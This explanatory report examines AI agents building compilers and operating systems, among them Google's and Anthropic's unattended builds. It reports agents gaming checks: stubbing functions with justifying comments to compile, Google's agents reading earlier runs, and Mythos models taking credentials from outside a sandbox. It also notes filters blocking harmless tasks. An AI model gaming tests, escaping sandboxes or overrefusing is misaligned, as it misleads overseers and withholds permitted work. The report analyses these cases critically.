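| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 at the peak | About 64 |
| Time | Two weeks | Close to a week for the longest run | 11 days |
| Code | About 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | About 1 million lines added |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Not stated | About $165,000 |
| Main checks | GCC and existing test suites | Web standards and sample images | The Zig original and its test suite |
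| Human role after the start | Adding and improving tests | New instructions between runs | Monitoring and changing instructions |

Agents produce more dependable programs when they have a better oracle. Bun had the most complete oracle, and people use the port every day. Cursor's agents could read the web standards and compare screenshots with a sample image, but that left much of the browser's behaviour unchecked. Sumner also had a newer model and a much easier design problem, so the oracle isn't the only explanation for the difference.

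### Which parts of an operating system can a program check?

A new operating system has no equivalent of GCC or Bun's test suite. Carlini's method worked because files compiled by two different C compilers can be combined in one kernel. An agent can't combine parts of two kernels the same way. For example, it can't put xv6's scheduler into its own kernel, because each scheduler depends on how the rest of its kernel stores programs and takes locks.

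Many individual parts can still be checked automatically, often by running them in an emulator or comparing them with Linux:

| Part | Possible automatic check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Page tables | Translate many addresses with a separate program and compare the results | Old translations that a processor still holds |
| Interrupts and context switches | Fill the registers with known values, interrupt the program thousands of times and look for changes | Errors that need unusual timing |
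| Locks | Record the order in which code takes them and report contradictions | Code paths that the tests never reach |
| System calls | Run the same program on Linux and compare the output | Missing security checks and calls the program doesn't use |
| File storage | Cut the emulator's power at many points, then have Linux examine the disk | A real disk that reorders writes differently |
| Networking | Exchange messages with a Linux machine | Faults in the driver for a real network card |
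| Windows and input | Send artificial clicks and key presses and compare screenshots | Whether a person finds the desktop usable |

Some of these checks work only if the new system copies an existing one. Linux can examine the disk only if the agent used a disk format that Linux can read, and it can run the same program only if the two systems offer compatible system calls. An agent that invents its own formats loses these checks and can rely only on its own tests. Builders therefore have a good reason to imitate the design of Linux or Windows, which the Manifold question allows.

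A mathematical proof can cover cases that tests miss. Researchers have proved that the code of seL4, a kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines of C, matches its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years and holds only if the hardware behaves as documented. Agents may make such proofs much less work, but a proof can't help if the specification itself is wrong.

An agent also needs to test with large programs such as Doom, because the parts could pass every check in the table and still not work together. When a large program fails, though, it is hard to tell which part caused the failure.

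### What goes wrong, and do the remedies work?

Agents can destroy each other's work within minutes. When Sumner first set the agents to translate every file, they shared one folder. About two minutes in, one agent ran a git command that sets aside all unsaved changes, and another ran a command that discards them. Separate copies for all 64 agents would have filled the disk, so Sumner made four copies, each shared by 16 agents, and banned most git commands. That let the translation continue. The agents could also disrupt each other by running Bun's stress tests, which could use up the machine's memory or network connections. Sumner limited what each test could use, but the machine still crashed several times.

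A kernel would cause less of this trouble, because every agent can test its version in its own emulator. Conflicts over design would be harder. If one agent changes which lock protects a list while another writes code that uses the old lock, git reports no conflict and both versions compile. Separate copies can't prevent that, so somebody has to decide such rules early and write them down.

Agents can also pass a test without doing the work it is meant to check. When Sumner asked them to get every component to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. Google's agents, which worked in seven roles, also cheated in one case while building their operating system.

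One of Bun's 19 faults came from a less obvious stand-in. An agent had set a limit to 64 as a temporary value, where the original used 2,048. This reduced the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The port passed the entire test suite, but some users' projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. An unfinished memory manager could similarly pass its tests if they never use much memory.

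Separate reviewers catch some of these problems. Sumner's reviewers saw only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection but immediately released the connection's memory. The library would have used that memory a moment later and then released it again. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but a reviewer spotted the error. Kernels contain many such faults, so the technique should work well for them too. But reviewers who see only the changes may miss an assumption made elsewhere in the program, and a reviewer based on the same model as the author may share its misunderstanding.

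The decline in quality as a program grows has proved harder to fix. Near the end of the compiler project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini responded by automatically testing each change and blocking any that broke existing code. Another agent merged duplicated functions, because agents often rewrite something that already exists. These measures helped, but Carlini concludes in an account for Anthropic that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6. Carlini tried hard to remove its remaining weaknesses, but the fixes kept breaking other things.

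Lin reports that the browser's error rate stayed small and steady at ten times that size. But Lin is describing errors that agents notice, such as code that doesn't compile, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Cursor's agents also wrote code that leaked memory or froze, and they didn't always notice problems that would have been obvious to a person using the browser. The Rust version of Bun is nearly as large and works well, but the agents that wrote it started from a design that people had already made work.

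An agent that writes an operating system from scratch has to make that design itself, and an early mistake can take days to fix. Lin's first simple browser had a structure that couldn't be extended into a full browser. In a later run, the agents badly broke the code while reorganising it into many self-contained parts, and they needed a few days to get it working again. An eight-day build like Anthropic's could just about fit in a delay that long, but the Manifold question allows less than a day for the whole build.

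## What operating systems have people built by directing AI agents?

A person directing the agents can settle the early design and notice when the work goes wrong, the two things agents working alone have struggled with most. Such projects don't count for the Manifold question, but they help separate the difficulty of writing the code from the difficulty of planning and checking it.

Operating systems written mainly by AI agents have also become common. In October 2026, Phoronix's *Another Week, Another Vibe Coded OS; Closed-Source In The Name Of Security* remarked that news of another one appears almost every week. ("Vibe coding" means producing software mostly by prompting an AI, often without reading the code.) That week's example was NULLos, whose developer claims it has a new boot loader, kernel and C compiler. LowEndBox quotes OSDev Wiki's traditional advice that nobody should attempt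 an operating system without about ten years of programming experience. The project it was describing was less than a month old, and its developer looked too young to have that experience.

### VibeOS and ASOS

Kaan Şenol, a computer engineering student in Turin, built VibeOS with Claude Opus 4.5 and describes it in *VibeOS, an aarch64 Operating System built completely in Claude Code*. He had tried to build an operating system with earlier models, starting with the first version of ChatGPT, but the last of them, which he thinks was Claude Sonnet 3.6, couldn't even write "hello" on the screen. VibeOS runs in QEMU and on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a small, cheap computer. Users can play Doom, listen to music, view images and write programs. The work took about a month with many breaks, or roughly two weeks of daily effort. Tech Newsday's *Student builds a working operating system with AI* (2026)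 reports 64 sessions.

Şenol wrote no code and says he doesn't know systems programming. He divided the work into small steps and watched for signs that Claude was going wrong. When a bug involved more files than Claude could read at once, he gave the files to Google's Gemini, asked for the cause in plain English and passed the answer back to Claude. Before starting a difficult feature, he had Claude read the logs of earlier sessions, because he thought it otherwise wrote code fit only for a demonstration. He doesn't report a comparison without the logs, so their effect is uncertain.

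VibeOS arguably reached the third level, the desktop prototype, by January 2026. It has a graphical interface, files, input and storage on a physical computer. But it has no memory protection or system calls, so any program can overwrite the kernel. Wikipedia's *VibeOS* article says the system relies mainly on cooperative scheduling, and that its C compiler and version of Python are existing programs. A strict reader of MaxHarms's criteria would reject VibeOS for its memory management alone.

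Two months later, *I Vibe Coded an Entire Operating System From Scratch* (Smadi, 2026) described ASOS, which has both missing features. Each program gets its own page tables and requests services through 34 system calls, and a preemptive scheduler switches between programs every 20 milliseconds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 wrote 25,709 lines of C and assembly, not counting Doom, in eight days and 82 commits (saved sets of changes). Smadi paid about $88 for usage beyond the subscription. ASOS has a desktop with up to 16 windows, a text editor, a calculator, a drawing program and a playable version of Doom that flickers slightly. Smadi reports no test on a physical computer.

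Smadi, a senior software engineer, controlled this project more closely than Şenol controlled VibeOS. Smadi split it into 21 milestones, had one Claude session write detailed instructions for each, and gave them to Claude Code to carry out. Claude was also prompted to check risky code for errors. When Claude's proposal to keep data on a separate disk led to a series of bugs that it couldn't fix, Smadi resolved them by going back to a single disk image.

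Smadi sums up the division of labour as "I built this OS, with AI", but admits that Claude's explanations of its own code, such as the page tables, eventually stopped making full sense. Checking every small decision would have made the project take at least ten times longer. Smadi therefore controlled the plan and the visible results, but had to trust much of the code.

### Giving the agents more freedom

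In *vibix* (dburkart, 2026), the agents also do much of the planning. The project began in April 2026 to test how far Claude and Cursor agents could get with a kernel by working through a list of open tasks on GitHub. A "manager" agent divides a large goal into tasks. A "researcher" agent reads technical documentation and writes a design, which four simulated reviewers criticise for up to four rounds. "Engineer" agents write the code, respond to an automated reviewer and take the next task. A person starts the process, approves its scope if the request was vague, and steps in when something breaks badly.

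After 37 days, vibix was a Rust kernel that could boot in QEMU, read a disk and run ordinary programs, but its developer described no desktop. It still had 56 open tasks, some of which may have been planned features rather than bugs. Its tests are unusually thorough for a hobby kernel. Each of 116 test programs boots as a separate kernel in QEMU, and an existing test suite checks the file functions. A simulator replays the scheduler's decisions from a fixed seed, so the agent can reproduce rare timing errors, and it tries 10,000 new seeds every night. This is a good way to deal with race conditions, but it covers only the parts of the kernel that the simulator can run.

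The most capable kernel of this kind may be Ginux. Kurtzer, who co-founded the Linux server system CentOS, reports in *Ginux* that one continuous agent task produced it in eleven days, following the architecture, milestones and acceptance criteria he had set. The kernel is written in Rust. It runs some unmodified programs from Alpine Linux and starts Rocky Linux 10's software as far as the stage where several users could log in without a graphical desktop. These programs are a more independent check than the agent's own tests. Such a system wouldn't count for the Manifold question, though, because the AI has to write all of the system's software.

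### A Windows-like kernel in 38 minutes

Suiche's project provides the most precise record of how quickly a model can write a kernel. The first account of the project, *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, is written in the voice of an AI that calls Suiche "my human", and it ends with a recruitment notice for a company that builds security agents. The figures come from a transcript of the session, and no outsider is known to have confirmed them.

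Claude Fable 5 was told to write a modern, well-documented kernel in Rust, compatible with the Windows NT kernel. It started from an empty folder and listed seven tasks in order of dependency. It wrote the basic data structures first, then the code for interrupts and memory, the scheduler, and finally device requests. Within 38 minutes it had written about 5,100 lines in 27 files. The kernel started in QEMU and passed 14 self-tests, which included allocating memory, waking a sleeping thread and sending data to a dummy device.

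Maxime Chevalier asked whether a model could produce enough text in that time, and how many times it could have compiled and started the kernel. Suiche answered that Fable 5 produced about 407,000 tokens at 130 to 180 a second, and that starting the kernel takes eight seconds. Fable 5 needed few starts because it first tested parts of the kernel as ordinary programs, which took seconds. Its first attempt to start the whole kernel, after about 35 minutes, succeeded.

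The token count supports Suiche's point that the agent needed little trial and error. If each line averages ten tokens, the finished 5,100-line kernel contains about 51,000 tokens, so Fable 5 produced eight tokens for every one it kept, compared with about 140 in Carlini's much larger compiler project. But Suiche also says almost all of the output was code, which is hard to reconcile with such a short kernel. Much of the output was probably Fable 5's hidden reasoning.

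Suiche gives two examples of errors that Fable 5 caught before the first start:

- After handling an interrupt, a kernel has to tell the interrupt controller that it has finished. Fable 5 noticed that its kernel could switch to another thread before doing so. The controller might then have held back further interrupts, including those from the timer, and the scheduler would have stopped.
- NT gives each processor a priority level that determines which interrupts can reach it. In Fable 5's tests, all threads shared a single level, so they interfered with one another and one of 12 tests failed. Fable 5 gave each thread its own level.

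Only the first of these errors would have stopped the real kernel. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes the second as an error in the code that imitated the processor during tests, so finding it is weaker evidence that the agent can find faults in a kernel.

The 38-minute kernel couldn't run any outside programs. Over the next eight days, Suiche directed Claude Opus 4.8 through 7,491 model turns of debugging, compared with Fable 5's 197 turns. Opus 4.8 added about 7,400 lines in new files and made about 1,290 edits. The kernel can now load some unmodified Windows drivers and run three small Microsoft tools, `sort.exe`, `choice.exe` and `where.exe`. The Windows command prompt starts and exits but can't yet carry out arbitrary commands. To run these programs, Opus 4.8 had to write replacements for parts of two Windows libraries.

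Suiche says the result shows that a model can plan a small kernel, write it and get it to start in very few attempts. He doesn't claim that the kernel is correct or ready to trust. Fable 5 also wrote the self-tests, and at the time nobody had tested the kernel with random input or with tools that search systematically for timing errors. It is much smaller than the real Windows kernel, which has millions of lines of code. Suiche's first account describes the task as one "with no prior solutions to copy", which goes too far because ReactOS, a free system that imitates Windows NT, has been public for decades.

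| System | Model | Time | Lines of code | Where it ran | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeOS | Claude Opus 4.5, with Gemini for debugging | About a month | Not stated | QEMU, Raspberry Pi Zero 2W | None known |
| Vib-OS | Claude | Not stated | Over 25,000 | QEMU; the developer also claims several physical computers | One reviewer, in QEMU |
| ASOS | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 8 days | 25,709 | No physical computer named | None known |
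| vibix | Claude and Cursor agents | 37 days by mid-May 2026 | Not stated | QEMU | None known |
| Suiche's kernel | Claude Fable 5, then Opus 4.8 | 38 minutes, then 8 days | About 5,100, then 7,400 more | QEMU | None known |
| Ginux | Not stated | 11 days | Not stated | PC-type (x86-64) system | No independent security audit |
| NULLos | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None known |

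### Is the core the quick part?

Suiche's project suggests that a model can write the core of an operating system quickly and then spends most of its time on everything else. Comparing 38 minutes with eight days exaggerates this, because the 38 minutes include only active work while the eight days include breaks. The number of turns is a fairer measure, and 97% of them came after the core was finished.

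The two stages also used different models. Suiche chose Opus 4.8 for the later work because Fable 5's safety filters can block harmless tasks that resemble computer security. He says a US government order also forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release. Fable 5 might have finished the remaining work sooner.

VibeOS fits the pattern too. Şenol first planned a text-only system with games such as Snake, then kept adding features. The USB driver took a long time, and so did speeding up the system on the Raspberry Pi, which required turning on the processor's data cache. He never got the Pi's Wi-Fi, graphics processor or HDMI sound to work, though he thinks all three are probably possible.

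ASOS doesn't fit it as well. Smadi took five of the eight days to get from an empty folder to a working command line, and only three to add the desktop, its programs and Doom. Later features also took fewer tokens because they could rely on the finished kernel. Calendar days are a crude measure here, since Smadi reached the subscription's usage limit every day and the total includes time spent waiting.

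The ASOS kernel's boot loader and memory manager went fairly smoothly, but Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly failed to add support for FAT32, an existing disk format, and eventually broke the startup process. Opus 4.6 repaired it in about half an hour. Porting Doom took another two to three hours, and Smadi found it harder than many parts of the kernel. Smadi's explanation is that models have been trained on plenty of hobby kernels but few ports of Doom to unfamiliar systems.

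Novelty can't be the whole explanation, because FAT32 is old and well documented. With FAT32, Doom, Şenol's USB driver and Suiche's Microsoft programs, the agent's code had to match something the agent hadn't designed. An agent that writes both a scheduler and the programs that use it can change either to make them fit, but it can't change a USB controller or `sort.exe`. ASOS's window manager is an exception. Opus 4.6 designed all of it but still needed several rounds of debugging, because parts such as mouse clicks, window order and screen updates affected one another.

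Choosing a simple computer would remove some of this difficulty for an agent working unattended, but to pass the Doom test, the agent would still have to make its code work with someone else's program.

### What happens when an outsider tries the system?

Vib-OS was described more impressively than any of these systems, and it is the only one that an outsider is known to have tested thoroughly. PC Gamer reports that Claude wrote the code, and Bug.hr's *Kako to izgleda kad se vibe kodira operacijski sustav* puts it at more than 25,000 lines, about the size of ASOS. According to the project's README, the description that accompanies the code, Vib-OS runs on ordinary PCs, recent Macs and two models of Raspberry Pi. The README also lists networking and a full version of Doom, with screenshots of the game.

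The YouTube reviewer Tirimid spent hours getting Vib-OS to start in QEMU on a Linux PC. The desktop appeared, but clicking the "New Folder" button or the Doom icon did nothing, and Notepad seemed unable to load or save a file. Tirimid's checklist included a tick for Snake because the game technically ran, but Bug.hr explains that it ran far too fast unless the player held the window with the mouse.

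Vib-OS's developer told Tom's Hardware that Tirimid had tested the PC version, which the README describes as buggy, and that the system runs best in QEMU on a Mac. The objection is fair, because a test of one version doesn't show how well the others work. But the README also listed Tirimid's setup as compatible. And if the system runs best in an emulator on a Mac, the claim that it supports several physical machines needs much better evidence.

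Other developers have been more candid. Şenol, Suiche and Kurtzer all state serious limitations, and no known outside test has contradicted them. But accurate statements can still mislead when they appear together. Şenol opens by saying that VibeOS "boots on real hardware, browses the web, runs DOOM", but explains further down that networking works only in QEMU, so the Raspberry Pi version can't browse the web. Tech Newsday reports that modern websites routinely crash the system even in QEMU.

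Public code makes such claims easier to check. TechSpot's *CentOS co-founder creates a Linux-compatible kernel in just 11 days* (2026) reports that Kurtzer has released Ginux on GitHub under a free licence, so anyone can try it on another machine. The NULLos developer keeps the source code secret and told Phoronix that this makes the system safer, because a lone developer can't be infiltrated and a team might leak code. But if AI agents wrote most of NULLos, its only human reviewer may struggle to understand it, as Smadi did. Outsiders with a copy could still test whether it starts and its compiler works.

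## What did the unattended builds by Google and Anthropic show?

Google and Anthropic claimed that agents had built an operating system with nobody directing them. This is a bolder claim than Kurtzer's about Ginux, but outsiders have much less to check it with, whereas anyone can download Ginux's code and try it. Both companies were also promoting the models that did the work. Google's account is still more informative than an ordinary advertisement because it includes several details that weaken its headline claim.

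### Google's build

Google (2026) announced its build on 19 May in *Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)*. Google had just launched version 2.0 of Antigravity, its app for running coding agents, along with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model used for the build. It asked the agents for a working operating system that could run FreeDoom, a free set of levels, pictures and sounds for the Doom game program. The request covered the kernel, process and memory management, a file system, and drivers for the display and keyboard.

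The run used 93 subagents, which are agents that another agent starts for a particular job. They made 15,314 calls to the model and used more than 2.6 billion tokens, which would have cost an outside customer $916.92. Each call averaged about 170,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, but the agents probably wrote only a small part of that. The model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the conversation each time. New input came to 339 million tokens. AI companies charge much less for text that their computers have just processed, which is how the total cost could be so low.

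Google's post doesn't say how long the run took or how many agents worked at the same time. The 12-hour figure comes from company figures that mcp.directory quotes. If an average call took 30 seconds, which is only a guess, about 11 agents would have been active at any moment. Therefore, 93 is more likely to be the total for the whole run than the number active at once.

### Seven roles in place of a supervisor

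Şenol and Smadi had to notice when Claude was stuck, start a new session and pass on what the old one had learned. Google gave these jobs to other agents. Its scaffold has seven roles:

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Sentinel | Turns the user's request into a clear task, starts the Orchestrator and watches overall progress, but makes no technical decisions |
| Orchestrator | Divides the work into milestones, starts other agents and combines their reports, but never writes code |
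| Explorer | Studies the requirements and earlier logs and writes a plan |
| Worker | Writes the code, builds it and runs tests |
| Reviewer | Checks the Worker's changes for design errors, unusual cases and mismatches between parts |
| Critic | Tries to break the result with hostile tests |
| Auditor | Checks that the code really does what it appears to do |

Suppose the next milestone is the keyboard driver. The Orchestrator starts an Explorer, which writes a plan, and then a Worker, which carries it out. A Reviewer might notice that the driver reports key presses in a format that the rest of the system isn't built to handle. A Critic might simulate hundreds of key presses in a second to see whether the driver loses any.

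The Auditor looks for code that passes its tests without doing the work, such as a function that always returns the answer the test checks for, or one that reports saving a file when it hasn't. The Sentinel can't tell the user that the project is finished until after a final audit. Because this audit comes after the other work, it should cause less delay than the checkpoint that Lin removed from Cursor's browser project.

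Google also automated agent replacement. The Orchestrator counts the agents it has started, and at a set limit it saves its information about the project to files and starts a successor with the same goals. A timed check finds agents that have stopped updating their progress files, perhaps because a compiler has frozen, and the Sentinel replaces them. Some of the 93 agents were probably replacements.

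Google reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model from its more expensive line, couldn't build the system. If both models had the same prompts and scaffold, the newer model must be the reason the later build succeeded. But Google doesn't say whether the prompts and scaffold were the same, or how many attempts it made with the older model.

### The run that finished too quickly

The first time Google's agents built a complete operating system, they finished suspiciously fast. Google found that they had been reading conversations from earlier runs, which its staff had forgotten to delete. The company added measures against cheating and started again, and it says the agents succeeded without cheating in the new run.

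Google deserves credit for admitting this, but it also means the announced run wasn't the first attempt. The agents could read earlier conversations only because there had been earlier runs, none of which had produced a complete system. The $916.92 covers only the announced run. Ten failed runs of the same size would have raised the total to about $10,000, which is still cheap, but they would also have given Google's staff ten chances to see what went wrong and improve the scaffold.

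Google says in its post that it will explain its measures against cheating, but it describes only the Auditor in any detail. This agent looks for fake functions and hard-coded test answers, so it might not notice a working scheduler copied from someone else's kernel. Google may have taken other measures, such as blocking access to old files, but the post doesn't list them.

### What was missing from Google's system?

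Google calls the result barebones and says it lacks floating-point arithmetic, hardware acceleration, complex multithreading, sandboxing, just-in-time compilation, and complex audio and video decoding. Only some of these gaps matter for a comparison with Windows 95. Sandboxing, which confines a program to limit the damage it can do, is expected of modern systems, but Windows 95 didn't have it either.

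The lack of support for floating-point arithmetic is more serious. Programs use this arithmetic to calculate with fractions and very large numbers, and spreadsheets, drawing programs and web browsers depend on it. Doom doesn't, because its programmers represented fractions with whole numbers so that the game would run on cheap processors of the early 1990s. It can therefore run well on a system that couldn't run much of the ordinary software of 1995. To support floating-point arithmetic, a kernel has to save an extra set of registers whenever it switches between programs that use them, which is a modest job but requires changes to the scheduler.

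Multithreading lets one program do several things at once, such as printing a document while the user keeps typing. Windows 95 supported it. Google says only that its system lacks "complex" multithreading, so it may support a simple form.

Google's post doesn't mention windows, a mouse or a network connection, and the request it describes didn't include them. The build therefore belongs at the second level, the single-application system, and provides little evidence about whether the same agents could have produced a desktop.

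### Anthropic's build

Six months later, Anthropic also claimed a build with a desktop. It launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that an Anthropic engineer had asked the model to design a prototype operating system. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo*, Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days without a break.

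Anthropic says the system boots on a laptop and has its own kernel, drivers, file storage, windows and installer. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* also lists a login screen. CNews describes a desktop much like Windows 10 or a typical version of Linux, with a start menu at the bottom left, a clock at the bottom right, and close and resize buttons at the right of each window.

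Some of these features are stronger evidence than others. A login screen is only a password prompt, and it protects nothing unless the kernel also stops users from reading each other's files. An installer is harder to fake because it normally has to write a working copy of the system to a disk in a form the firmware can start, which tests the disk driver, the file system and the boot process together.

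The system also has built-in Claude features. A laptop is almost certainly too small to run Fable 5.2, so these features probably send requests to Anthropic's servers. If the features work, the system must exchange encrypted messages over the internet, which takes far more than a driver for the network card. It would be useful to know whether the agents wrote the encryption code themselves or used a library. MaxHarms would probably allow a library, since encryption is useful in almost any program.

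CNews adds that Anthropic didn't say which laptop it used or how much memory and disk space the system needs. Without those details, it's impossible to tell whether the system runs on only one carefully chosen machine, although one would be enough for the Manifold question.

Nobody outside Anthropic has reported trying the operating system. The press reports all rely on Anthropic's announcement, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) does say that three outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, tested the model before its release. (Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser restrictions on cybersecurity and biology.)

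Tests of the model make Anthropic's claim more plausible. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes METR's judgement that the model is a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, although METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic also told METR that the model solves most of a set of research tasks that would each take an academic about a month. Epoch AI, however, found that Fable 5.2 didn't meet the standard of an employee on Epoch's own work. Building an operating system is probably more like METR's tasks, because an agent can check much of the system by running it in an emulator.

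### How much bigger was Anthropic's effort?

Google's 93 agents could have put in at most 1,116 agent-hours in 12 hours, and Anthropic's 1,000 agents at most 192,000 in eight days, which is 172 times as many. The true ratio could be much smaller or larger, since some agents may not have worked the whole time. Anthropic's system does much more than Google's, but the difference in agent-hours is too large to attribute the extra features to a better model alone.

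None of the press reports gives a cost for Anthropic's build, but the Bun port allows a rough estimate. About 64 agents worked on the port for 11 days and used $165,000 worth of tokens, or about $234 per agent per day. At that rate, running 1,000 agents for eight days would cost about $1.9 million, or about $190,000 if only 100 of them worked at any one time. Bun's agents used an earlier and differently priced version of Fable, so the actual cost could fall outside this range.

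A university group could afford to repeat Google's run several times but probably couldn't repeat Anthropic's even once, so confirmation of Anthropic's result will have to come from the company's own code and records, or from another large company.

### Did people help?

Rabanser and colleagues criticized Google within days of the announcement, mainly for the phrase "single prompt". They pointed out that Google admitted halfway through its post that the prompts ended up many thousands of lines long. They also asked how specific the prompts were and how many attempts it took to write them.

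This objection confuses the request for an operating system with the instructions for organising the agent team. The thousands of lines mentioned in Google's post are the team instructions, which cover matters such as when an Orchestrator should hand over to a successor. The request itself may still have been short. But the critics have good reason to ask about the longer instructions, because nobody outside Google can tell whether they also contain advice on writing kernels. A sentence such as "set up interrupts before you start the scheduler" could save the agents hours of work.

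Some evidence suggests that the instructions are general. Google reports that its agents also reproduced AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, and built a photo editor, a messaging app and a tool for group work. It also gave customers on its $200-a-month plan access to what it calls the exact same team of agents, through a command called `/teamwork-preview`, so outsiders could test the claim. If the team could build an operating system from an outsider's one-line request, Google's wording of the request can't have been essential. If it then did much worse on an unfamiliar program of similar size, that would suggest Google had tuned it for operating systems.

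Rabanser and colleagues also complain that Google doesn't define human intervention. Google says the final run had no additional guidance or corrections, but it doesn't say whether anyone restarted it, approved an action or fixed a problem by hand. This matters because customers may have to restart the agents or approve their actions. Google tells customers they can buy more credit and type "Continue" if the agents run out, and a customer's permission settings may require a person to approve certain commands.

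A fair judge would probably ignore "Continue" prompts, since they give the agents no information about the work. But someone who reads each command before approving it is overseeing the project, even if they never refuse one, and MaxHarms rules out oversight as well as feedback. Google may have used neither "Continue" prompts nor approvals in its final run, but its promise of no "guidance or corrections" doesn't exclude them.

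Despite these objections, the critics praise Google for publishing the exact cost and number of tokens, which many companies leave out. They also accept that the run adds to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks, with little or no human help, without getting stuck. One reader replied that Google revealed too little to show whether its agents got stuck. That is true of Google's post alone, but the C compiler and the Bun port also support the critics' conclusion, and their builders described far more of what went wrong.

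Most of the criticism applies to Anthropic too. Fable 5.2 must have had some scaffold to direct more than 1,000 agents, but the press reports barely describe it. One Russian report, *Claude Fable 5.2 создала с нуля операционную систему за восемь дней*, says the engineer's prompt was short, but it took its information from another news site. The number of earlier attempts by Anthropic is unknown.

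The reports also disagree about how much people helped. CNews writes that nobody took part beyond setting the task. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable e Mythos 5.2* says Fable 5.2 organises groups of agents with "limited" human intervention, and gives the operating system as its example. Either wording may be the journalist's own, so neither is conclusive evidence of how much people helped.

Someone at Anthropic probably had to put the system on the laptop or connect the laptop in advance, and a video of a working desktop can't show whether anyone also helped with the build. Starting the laptop after the agents had finished would not count as help. But if a person told the agents that the keyboard didn't respond, and they then repaired the driver, they received the kind of feedback that MaxHarms forbids.

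### Did the agents write the code or remember it?

Google notes in its post that simple operating systems are a common project for computer science students and that many are public, so a reader might wonder whether the result was intelligence or "just regurgitation". To address this, Google had the agents reproduce AlphaZero, a task closer to research.

That is a weak test because AlphaZero's method has been public since 2017 and programmers have published many versions of it, so a model could have learned those from its training data too. Success on another task also can't show where the operating system's code came from. Rabanser and colleagues note that Google reports no comparison with existing code and no search of the agents' logs.

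Starting from an empty folder doesn't show that Anthropic's agents built the operating system from scratch either, because agents can fill an empty folder with downloaded files or code they remember. The agents that built Anthropic's C compiler had no internet access. It is unclear from the press reports whether the same was true of the agents that built the operating system.

Logs are the best way to find downloaded code. They record each command an agent runs, so an investigator can search them for visits to code-sharing sites, installed packages and files opened outside the project folder. If a large amount of working code, such as 4,000 lines, appears in one step with no earlier drafts or failed tests, the agent probably copied it. Copying is a realistic worry because looking up source code was the most common form of cheating in ProgramBench once agents had internet access.

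Newer models may break such rules less often. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 situations in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the situations, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But rare behaviour has more chances to occur in a large team. If each of 1,000 agents had a 0.1% chance of fetching forbidden code, and their choices were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Because every agent can copy from the shared project, forbidden code fetched by one agent could end up in the work of others.

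Logs can't show that an agent wrote code from memory, because that looks the same as writing new code. To detect it, an investigator has to compare the finished code with existing systems. Simple word-for-word matching misses a copy with different names, so comparison programs first remove the names. Take these two lines:

- `for (i = 0; i < count; i++) free(list[i]);`
- `for (k = 0; k < total; k++) free(items[k]);`

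If the comparison program replaces every name a programmer could choose with N, both lines become `for (N = 0; N < N; N++) N(N[N]);`. It then cuts the code into short overlapping pieces and counts how many also occur in the other system. Universities use this method to catch students who copy programming homework.

One matching line doesn't show copying, since thousands of programs contain a loop like this. Hardware also forces kernels to resemble one another. Every driver for a PS/2 keyboard on an ordinary PC has to read key codes from the same numbered port, so even programmers who have never seen each other's work will write similar code. The investigator therefore needs a baseline, such as the similarity between two independently written kernels.

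Arbitrary choices are better evidence. xv6 overwrites freed memory with the value 1 and assumes that the computer has 240 megabytes of memory. Neither choice is necessary, so a new kernel with both would almost certainly have got them from xv6. Unusual error messages, spelling mistakes in comments and old bugs can also reveal a source. Translating the code into another programming language defeats the simple method above, but some of these clues survive. Error messages often survive compilation too, so outsiders could learn something about the code's origins even if Anthropic released only an installable copy.

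Models can reproduce what they have read, as Google's Gemini 3 Flash did with a fix from SWE-bench Verified. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that a model repeats training text word for word more often if the model is larger, if the text appeared many times in the training data, or if the prompt contains more of the passage. Popular teaching kernels appear especially often in training data because students and hobbyists have posted so many copies of them.

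But repeating a two-line fix is very different from reproducing a whole operating system. If Gemini 3.5 Flash had memorized a complete kernel, its agents would hardly have needed 15,314 calls to write it out. They presumably spent many of those calls finding and fixing mistakes. Even if a model had memorized one kernel's memory manager and another's file system, it would still have to make them work together. Both builds therefore most likely combined memorized code with new work, and comparing them with existing code could show how much of each there was.

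Training on existing operating system code matters for the Manifold question only if the agents copied that code closely enough to break the rule against importing or adapting it. It matters more for judging AI in general from these builds. Rabanser and colleagues argue that even without direct copying, patterns from the training data may make an operating system relatively easy for an agent to build, so success reveals little about its ability to write truly new software. The argument also applies to Anthropic's desktop, because Linux, Haiku and SerenityOS have all published the code for their drivers, windows and installers.

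### How do the builds compare with the Manifold question?

Neither build clearly meets all of the question's conditions. Anthropic's took eight days, which is too long, and faster computers alone might not fix that. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. If the agents used the standard mode and spent all their time producing text, fast mode could cut the eight days to 3.2. The real saving would be smaller, because compilers and tests would take as long as before. To finish within a day, the agents would also have to waste less work or divide it better.

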